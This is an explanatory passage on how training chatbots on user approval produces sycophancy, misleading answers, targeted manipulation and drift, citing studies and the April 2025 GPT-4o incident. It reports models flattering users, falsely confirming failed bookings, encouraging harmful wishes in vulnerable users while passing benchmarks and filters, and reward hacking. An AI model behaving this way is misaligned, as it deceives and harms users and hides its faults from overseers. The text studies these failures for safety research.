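Cursor's engineers described their approach as unusual. Jackson and colleagues wrote in the post on Tab that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or the judgements of paid labellers, and released a new model only every few months. They couldn't observe their competitors' training, but what OpenAI and Meta have published fits that description better than it fits a cycle of a few hours.

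Paid contractors supplied the feedback for InstructGPT, but OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o also included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Meta's work on heart reactions went further by making user reactions a separate training objective and measuring the effect in a live product. But Han and colleagues describe two versions of a model trained on stored reactions, not a model that Meta kept updating on reactions to its latest replies.

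Terms of service and statements that a chatbot "trains on user data" reveal little about how a company uses its users' conversations. Meta's researchers say they analysed de-identified conversations under Meta AI's terms, and permission of that kind covers many uses. A company can take users' questions as prompts for paid annotators, copy good replies as examples for SFT, or turn ratings into rewards. It can also use the conversations only to decide what to test.

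Users can influence a model even when their reactions never become rewards. A conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) divided model development into two loops. In the outer loop, developers study users' feedback and run A/B tests to see which checkpoint people prefer, then write new evaluations and harder training tasks. The inner loop trains the model on those tasks. A thumbs-down may then affect the model only after an engineer has decided what was wrong and built a task around it. This is slower than Cursor's cycle, but it gives engineers a chance to reject feedback that would make the model worse.

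Such a process can still count as online learning from users if their reactions to each release shape the next, even when releases are several months apart. Cursor has described a much faster and more direct version, but the published accounts don't show that large laboratories avoid learning from users in this way.

SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, announced in April 2026 that it planned to buy Cursor. In July, Peers reported in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* that SpaceX's AI unit and Cursor had jointly introduced Grok 4.5, a model for coding and other work. The partnership gives SpaceX access to people who have built a live training system, but the joint release doesn't show that Grok learns from its users every few hours.

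## How training for approval produces flattery and manipulation

Training on people's approval can go wrong even when the reward model predicts approval perfectly, because people approve of some answers that are false or bad for them. Training then makes those answers more common. In the moon example, fresh labels could correct the reward model's mistake about the dog, but here the reward model has made no mistake for them to correct. The best-studied result is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.

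### Why better prediction doesn't help

Suppose a parent writes, "I told my daughter the astronauts could see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. That's right, isn't it?" The wall is far too narrow to see from that distance. Suppose the reference model agrees with the parent 20% of the time and otherwise corrects them, and 60% of parents prefer the answer that agrees. (These figures are invented.) A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits their choices exactly scores agreement 0.41 higher than correction. At $\beta=0.25$, the KL-penalised solution depends on how much of this gap the reward model has learned.

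| What the reward model has learned | Score gap | Answers that agree after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the preference | 0 | 20% |
| Half the gap | 0.20 | 36% |
| The exact gap | 0.41 | 56% |

The least accurate reward model does the least harm here. More comparisons from the same parents would bring the gap closer to 0.41, and the trained model would agree with the error more often.

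*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues from this kind of problem that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because the fault is in the signal itself. The paper is right that collecting more of the same comparisons wouldn't help, but some comparisons may have less of this fault than others. If the parents had looked up the answer before choosing, most of them would presumably have preferred the correction.

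### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's answers that agree, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing and the correcting answers. The KL-penalised solution changes the share that agree by

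$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

In the Great Wall example, $p$ is 0.2. If the correcting answer has a reward of zero, $m_1$ is 5.06 and $m_0$ is 1, so the share of answers that agree with the error rises from 20% to 56%. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, training raises this share only slightly when the reference model almost never agrees with the error. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward would raise the share to about 5%.

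When the KL penalty is strong, whether training increases or decreases agreement depends only on whether agreeing answers or corrections have the higher average reward. When the penalty is weak, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can dominate $m_1$, so training may increase agreement even though corrections score higher on average.

The same researchers traced the gap in average reward back to people's choices. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they considered the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing one. If a Bradley–Terry model can fit the choices exactly, agreement has the higher average reward whenever the average of these log-odds is positive. A majority may therefore prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs even though agreement has the lower average reward. For example, if 55% of people prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only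 5% do in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd, the log-odds are 0.20 for each of the nine pairs and −2.94 for the tenth. The average is −0.11, so the reward slightly favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user. They used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with the reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Increasing $n$ in best-of-$n$ sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT counterpart.

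So optimisation can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, and on most of these prompts the reward models favoured truthful answers. Because the experiment didn't collect human judgements of the answers, it can't show whether the reward models that favoured agreement had learned a human preference or represented human preferences wrongly.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person is likely to share the mistaken belief. They haven't tested this. If true, this matters a great deal for online learning from users, because users nearly always judge answers to their own prompts.

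### How strongly people prefer agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) was an early attempt to measure the preference. It used a regression to find which features of an answer predicted people's choices in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the most predictive features, but people also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

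That study doesn't show how often the agreement was a fault, since a good answer agrees with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues addressed this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 study at Meta. They had a language model judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. They did this for Anthropic's comparisons, votes from Chatbot Arena (a public site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts), and Community Alignment, a set of comparisons from annotators in five countries.

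| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally like flattery and models learn it from them. The overall preference is small, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right.

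A small preference can still have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in both the Anthropic and the Chatbot Arena data, close to the 60% in the Great Wall example. These figures include valid claims, so they don't measure a preference for falsehood. But a reward model trained on many cases of justified agreement may learn to reward agreement in general.

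The largest gap in the table comes from users who judged answers to their own prompts, which is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture. This is only weak support, because the three datasets also differ in their prompts, annotators and instructions. Still, the difference between +23.4 and −2.3 points suggests that developers can reduce the problem by choosing carefully whom they ask and how.

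### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) examines flattery about people's actions rather than agreement with factual claims. In one case The Decoder describes, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home if there are no bins. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

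The researchers tested eleven models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

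That last figure counts only responses that explicitly took a side, about a fifth of the total for a typical model. The overall 49% also seems to be an average of differences in percentage points, since a relative increase over the Reddit readers' rate of 0% is undefined. Even so, the models endorsed far more of the Reddit authors' behaviour than the readers did.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

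| | Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who got the flattering replies with people who got the critical ones. Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. Participants trusted replies less when they believed an AI had written them, but the replies influenced them just as much. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

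Participants also rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair". A reward model trained on these ratings would correctly predict higher ratings for flattering replies.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than from flattery making them less so. The researchers measured intentions right after a single conversation, not what people did later, and in the live chats nobody established who had been at fault. The evidence that people prefer flattering replies is stronger than the evidence of lasting harm. Nobody trained a model on the participants' ratings, so the study shows an incentive for sycophancy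 but not how much sycophancy such training would produce.

### Making wrong answers convincing

People may also approve of a wrong answer because they can't tell that it's wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes this more common. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a story of around 5,000 tokens and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program. Then 35 experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 programming students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

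For the stories, the researchers used a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a specialised one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the few simple tests that human evaluators tend to write.

| | Stories, general reward model | Stories, specialised reward model | Programming |
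|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF hardly changed the models' accuracy. Before RLHF, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more persuasive. Its incorrect programs became harder to read and more often passed the tests evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled evaluators far less often.

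*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* presented this as something that happens under ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that the set-up was far from ordinary. In the story task, training cut the stories off after about 480 tokens, so 86–88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were never given the story. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so training could only improve how convincing the argument sounded.

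Chandna and his co-authors reran the story task with the general reward model. They used a newer model that could read whole stories, let it reason before answering, and gave the reward model the story too. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy failed to learn the task, but the other changes must have helped stop the reward hacking.

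They didn't repeat the human evaluations, the specialised reward model or the programming experiment, where training also cut off about a third of the problems. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because human judges often lack the time to check a long source.

Given this exchange, the results are poor evidence that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead. They still show what can happen when the policy can't find the right answer and the judge can't check it. Users often can't check answers about medicine, tax or law either. Chandna and his co-authors accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on users' reactions has already had this effect in production.

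### Four simulated services

In an earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Other language models wrote the users' backgrounds, messages and ratings.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
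|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting the user's wish to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out the dangers |
| Booking travel | Not mentioning that the booking system had failed | To claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky choice | The user tries the harmful act and enjoys it | To persuade undecided users to go ahead |
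| Political questions | Agreeing with the user's politics | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The experiment simulated online learning from users through repeated rounds of KTO. In each round, the current model held conversations, simulated users rated them, and KTO trained the model on the most positive and most negative examples. The next round started from the updated model.

The original model rarely behaved badly except when advising on risky choices, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme with further rounds. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

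In the booking case, the user can't see the software the chatbot operates, so a false confirmation looks exactly like a true one and earns the same thumbs-up. An honest report of an error earns a thumbs-down. The ratings accurately record how users feel at that moment, but the user finds out about the missing ticket only after the rating has shaped the model.

### Harm aimed at 2% of users

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. This is plausible for bookings, where nobody can see the error, but not for therapy-style chats, where many people would object if a chatbot encouraged them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy-style chats with two kinds of user. Most had backgrounds describing them as independent, and they gave harmful encouragement low ratings. The rest had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent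 on the chatbot, and they rewarded the encouragement.

Even when only 2% of users were in the gullible group, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A model that encouraged everybody would have lost the approval of the other 98%. Because each user's background was part of the prompt, the model could get high ratings from both groups by treating them differently.

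The RLHF objective is an average over prompts, and the best answer to one prompt doesn't depend on how common that prompt is. Making gullible users rarer gives the model fewer examples to learn from, but it doesn't change which answers those users reward. The model could also use other differences between the groups, so the backgrounds didn't have to describe a user as gullible.

Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually knows nothing about the person judging its answer, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. A deployed chatbot may have a user's previous conversations or a stored profile. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests of 14 models, adding a matching profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, even without further training.

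### Why benchmarks missed it

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Even the models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as the original model. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original.

A benchmark measures behaviour on its own prompts, and these prompts lacked the cues that triggered the harmful answers. Including a representative sample of users would help only a little. If the chatbot encouraged harm in every conversation with the 2% of users and in no others, the average rate would rise by two percentage points. Developers would need to examine those users separately, which requires knowing how to identify them.

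Reading conversations from training is more promising, because they contain the cues. A language model judge could recognise most of the harmful behaviour in the therapy-style and political conversations, but it often missed the subtler persuasion in the other two settings. Outsiders can make this check only if the developer shares the training conversations.

The models' written reasoning also did not reliably warn of harmful behavior. When the researchers asked the therapy chatbot to reason before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, even though training had never rewarded this reasoning directly.

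### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy-style chats, but they improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. This is probably because the model learned how to answer general prompts from the safety data, but kept learning how to answer people with particular backgrounds from users' ratings.

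The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm with a strict cutoff. In a fourth version, they kept the harmful conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best, and combining their strengths didn't reliably improve the results further.

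In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming to have made bookings that didn't exist. Honestly reporting a failed booking still earned a bad rating, so training favoured other responses that could please the user and pass the filter. The chatbot learned to avoid the booking error by discouraging the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. This behaviour is harder to detect than a false booking claim, which a traveller would eventually discover.

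In the therapy-style and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, often a large share of all conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained. If the filter lets through mildly encouraging answers and users reward them, training makes encouragement more likely, and answers in the next round can be more strongly encouraging.

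### How far the simulations apply

All the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues say repeated trials with people would have been expensive and, in settings like these, possibly unethical. The simulated ratings were much more consistent than real feedback. Most real users don't rate an answer at all, and even a gullible person doesn't reward every piece of harmful encouragement.

The researchers acknowledge that the advice setting is the least realistic. The simulation made a harmful choice turn out pleasantly, and the user's good mood raised the chatbot's later ratings. The models were also small by current standards, and each trained on a narrow task in conversations of one or two turns. A commercial chatbot trains on many tasks and rewards at once.

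The experiments therefore can't show how often targeted manipulation will occur in a real product. They do show that simple training can produce it unintentionally when some users reliably reward harmful answers and the model can recognise those users. Better optimisation wouldn't remove the incentive to manipulate them.

### Sycophancy without human feedback

One reply is that sycophancy doesn't start with RLHF. Pretraining text contains plenty of flattery and agreement, and Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how much of current models' sycophancy comes from that text. Shapira and colleagues' formula also assumes that the reference model already agrees with some errors, because there is nothing to amplify if $p$ is zero.

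Replacing human judges with AI models doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an AI judge told to emphasise values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the Llama model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose judges were told to play down those values. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect. When they chose values at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it.

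So human feedback is one of several causes of sycophancy, which matters when choosing a remedy. But this is a weak defense of training on approval, because that training can still amplify a tendency the model already had.

### Penalising agreement

Developers can also train against sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest correction that stops RLHF from increasing it, which is to subtract

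$$\lambda=\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

from the reward of an answer that agrees with a false belief, whenever this number is positive. In the Great Wall example, $\lambda$ is 0.41, exactly the advantage that parents' preferences gave to agreement. The model then goes back to agreeing 20% of the time. Reducing sycophancy below the reference model's level would take a larger penalty.

The calculation is easy in an example where we know what is false. In practice, the training program has to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and people often imply their beliefs in how they phrase a question. Penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' automatic grader accounts for whether the user's claim is valid, and it matched human judgements in about 92% of test cases. But that test used a fixed set of answers, and a model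 trained against the grader could learn to produce the kinds of flattery it misses, just as the booking chatbot got round its filter.

Penalties are still worth using. Shapira and colleagues cite experiments in which a penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-$n$ sampling. Penalties work best where someone can establish the truth independently. For personal advice, where Cheng and colleagues found a lot of flattery, developers first have to decide what a good answer would be.

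### Longer-term satisfaction

Cheng and colleagues recommend optimising for long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction. This would help in some cases. For example, if users rated the booking chatbot after their trip, they would give a false confirmation a very low score.

But a longer horizon also gives the chatbot an incentive to change the user. Ordinary RLHF scores each answer by the reaction it gets. Training over a series of conversations instead maximises the expected total

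$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,\,y_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the user's state at conversation $t$, including their beliefs, mood and habits, and $y_t$ is the chatbot's answer. Each answer affects the next state. The chatbot can therefore raise the total by giving better answers or by making the user easier to please.

Suppose one chatbot encourages a lonely user to talk to friends and gets a rating of 0.7 in every conversation. Another discourages the user from talking to friends. The user dislikes this at first and gives a rating of 0.6, but comes to depend on the chatbot, and the rating rises by 0.04 with each further conversation. Training on first conversations alone would favour the chatbot that recommends friends, but training on total ratings over ten conversations would favour the one that fosters dependence, because it gets 7.8 and the other gets 7.0.

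The advice setting in Williams and colleagues' experiments was a two-step version of this, because the chatbot's first message influenced what the user did and therefore how the user rated the next one. The researchers also tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly over one or two steps. The case that longer horizons are dangerous therefore rests mostly on the argument about incentives, and current training methods may be too weak to teach models to exploit those incentives.

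Some measures that sound long-term would still reward flattery. Chai, for example, tracked how many users returned after 30 days, and participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues said they were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them. A measure is safer if the chatbot can't improve it by changing the user's mind. If the chatbot was asked to book a flight, developers could check whether the airline has a reservation. If it gave advice about a quarrel, they may have only the user's later opinion, which the advice helped to form.

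## How deployed models drift over repeated updates

A company that trains its model on user feedback updates it many times. Each update changes the answers people see, and their reactions to those answers shape the next update. Drift, an unintended change in a deployed model's behaviour, can build up over several updates even when each one looks harmless compared with the previous one.

### A changed model or changed users

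Suppose a chatbot agrees with 90% of the correct claims users make and 20% of the false ones. In March, 40% of users' claims are correct, so it agrees with 48% of all claims. In June, 60% are correct, and it agrees with 66%. (These figures are invented.) Some of that rise comes from users, who now make more correct claims. To find out how much, developers can run the June model on the March prompts. If it agrees with 54% of those claims, the model accounts for 6 points of the rise and the new mix of prompts for the other 12. In general,

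$$\sum_x p'(x)f'(x)-\sum_x p(x)f(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,[f'(x)-f(x)]+\sum_x [p'(x)-p(x)]\,f'(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is how often users send prompt $x$, $f(x)$ is how often the model agrees with it, and the primes mark the later month. The first sum on the right measures the change in the model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of failures in AI systems, also lists a third cause of changed answers: prompts grow longer over time, and the answers get worse as a result.

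A deployed model's answers to identical prompts may change even if its weights have not. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) separates changes to the model from changes to the system around it, such as its standing instructions, safety filters or the rules that decide which model answers a request. Faults in running the service can also change the answers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests.

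Outsiders can detect such changes cheaply, though they can't usually explain them. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 online model services every hour and recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token. These vary a little between requests, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests. They found 37 likely changes in over four months. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or show whether the answers got worse.

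### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions, so changes in users could not explain the results. In one task, the models had to reason step by step and decide whether a number was prime.

| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
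|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, average length of answer | 638 characters | 4 characters |
| GPT-3.5, correct answers | 49.6% | 76.2% |

Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that the first version of the study had used only prime numbers, so "yes" was always the right answer. In the essay's own test of 500 composite numbers (numbers that aren't prime), the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June one nearly always guessed "composite". On this account, both versions were equally bad at the task, and only the guess had changed.

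Chen and colleagues' figures above come from a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composites, which may not fully answer the objection. They drew the composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. This shortcut wouldn't work on the critics' test, which excluded numbers with small factors. The score alone can't rule out the shortcut, but it may not be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues read eight of the March model's answers and found the reasoning mostly sound.

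The essay distinguishes a model's capabilities, which come mostly from pretraining, from its behaviour, which later fine-tuning can change quickly. GPT-4's behaviour had clearly changed by June. In March, asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June it answered without the steps, so the request made no difference. A product that relied on those steps would have broken, whether or not the model could still do the reasoning.

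A test of sycophancy can go wrong in the same way. If the user is mistaken in every question, a model that learns to contradict every user gets a perfect score, so the test also needs questions where the user is right.

### Separating drift from chance

Average scores can also hide drift. If an update corrects 10% of a model's answers and makes another 10% wrong, accuracy stays the same although a fifth of the answers have changed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, therefore recommends running the same requests through two successive versions and counting how often the type of response changes, for example from an answer to a refusal. A high count isn't necessarily bad, since the update may have improved those responses, but developers can use the comparison to find which ones to read. This method doesn't detect changes within the same type of response, such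 as an answer that becomes more flattering.

A model can also answer the same question differently without any update, because it samples its tokens. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that developers should first compare a model with itself. If two samples from the same version differ on 5% of questions, a 6% difference between two versions is little evidence of drift. Kaplan also scores every version with the same AI judge, so that most of the judge's biases cancel out in the comparison.

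Kaplan tested this method by fine-tuning two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The change was concentrated in particular traits, such as complying with harmful requests, so one overall score would have missed it. One of the models could reason before answering, and when it did, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training data was harmful. Without reasoning, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A company that tests a model with reasoning on and then shortens the reasoning to save money could therefore release a model with drift that its tests had missed.

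*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users' delusions, reports a large apparent change in ChatGPT-5 between August and October 2025. In the August tests, harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one. When the researchers tested the model under the same name in October, the ratio had reversed. Another team had run the August tests, so differences in method could have contributed. But GPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, so a real change in ChatGPT-5, or in the system around it, is the more likely explanation.

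### How small updates add up

Drift doesn't require a mistake in any single update. Suppose a company trains its model in rounds with the same reward, and each round's KL penalty uses the previous checkpoint as the reference model. If every round reaches the exact solution, then

$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_{k-1}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Each round multiplies the probabilities by the same factor and rescales them. After $K$ rounds, the result is

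$$\pi_K(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{Kr(y)/\beta}=\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\beta/K)}$$

which is the solution for a single round with a penalty of $\beta/K$. Four cautious rounds at $\beta=1$ therefore end exactly where one reckless round at $\beta=0.25$ would. In the earlier example of the moon landing, the answer with the dog takes over:

| Rounds at $\beta=1$ | Answers with the dog | Mean true reward | KL from previous checkpoint | KL from original model |
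|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.29 | – | – |
| 1 | 5% | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 38% | 0.19 | 0.18 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 64% | −0.29 | 0.15 | 2.64 |

A developer who compared each checkpoint only with the previous one would see four small updates of about the same size. The total divergence is four times the sum of the divergences at each step, because KL divergences don't add up like distances.

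Real training often stops well short of the exact solution, so the build-up would usually be slower. Retraining the reward model between rounds also helps, because the exponent becomes the sum of the different rounds' rewards. Errors that differ from round to round then partly cancel out, and later reward models can penalise the dog. But a steady preference for flattery still accumulates. In the Great Wall example, every new reward model learns the parents' preference for the answer that agrees with them, and at $\beta=1$ the share of answers that agree rises from 20% to 27%, then 36%, 46% and 56%.

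### How a model changes the people it learns from

A deployed model can affect who uses it and what they want. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call this auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. For example, a news site that publishes inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, and it may make the remaining readers more interested in such articles. Either effect will make inflammatory articles look like a better choice in the site's future data.

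Even if no user's preferences change, users leaving can greatly change the feedback a chatbot is trained on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot with a gushing tone starts with 500 users who like the tone and 500 who dislike it. Each month it loses 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. After ten months, 409 and 174 remain, so the share who like the tone has risen from 50% to 70%. The ratings accurately reflect the preferences of the remaining users, but if the company retrains on those ratings, the chatbot will gush more and drive out more of the users who dislike it.

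An algorithm can cause such a shift without any incentive to do so. Krueger and colleagues studied when an incentive to change the data starts to influence what a system learns. In one test, a learner repeatedly chose between two actions. One immediately earned it half a point more than the other, but the other raised its next reward by a full point. The researchers trained the learner to consider only the immediate reward, and it almost always took the extra half point, as they intended.

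They then trained several learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. This selection brought back the long-term incentive, and the learners often switched to the other action, especially when there were many of them. Each learner still trained only on immediate rewards, but the ones that happened to choose the other action had put themselves in a better position by the time the researchers compared them.

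In a simulation of news recommendation, the same kind of selection made predictions more accurate and also changed users' interests faster. The simulation assumed that seeing an article makes people more interested in its topic, so it shows that choosing between versions can increase this effect, but not how strongly real products change their users.

### False feedback

Some people deliberately give false feedback to steer a model towards a political view or a product, or to weaken its safety training. This is called feedback poisoning. A company that updates its model directly from users' reactions gives those people a way to influence how the model behaves for everyone.

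False ratings do the most damage on topics that few honest users rate. If 73 of 100 honest users prefer answer A to answer B, 50 false votes for B reduce A's share to 49%, and the reward model then scores B slightly higher. The same 50 votes would make no visible difference among a million honest votes. A general test could easily miss the change on the rarely rated topic, because it would barely affect the model's average scores.

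Companies can limit each account's influence, look for groups of accounts that vote alike, and compare users' ratings with those of trusted reviewers. These checks work less well against manipulators who behave normally most of the time. They can also discard honest minority opinions, because a small group that sincerely disagrees can look much like a coordinated campaign.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

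The clearest public example of a harmful update is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so this was a periodic release rather than continuous learning from users.

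For each update, OpenAI's developers tested many small changes separately and then combined them. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company believed that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

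Changes that each pass testing separately can still cause a failure when combined. As an invented example, suppose the old rewards score an honest answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that margin by 0.2. The honest answer still leads by 0.3 after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.1 after all three. OpenAI has not published a comparison that removes one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs signal contributed.

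Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", though OpenAI says that sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to these impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

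According to The Decoder's summary of a later New York Times investigation, one candidate version, known internally as HH, did best in A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but management approved it anyway. If that account is right, staff detected the fault before release, but management gave their warning less weight than the A/B test.

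The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

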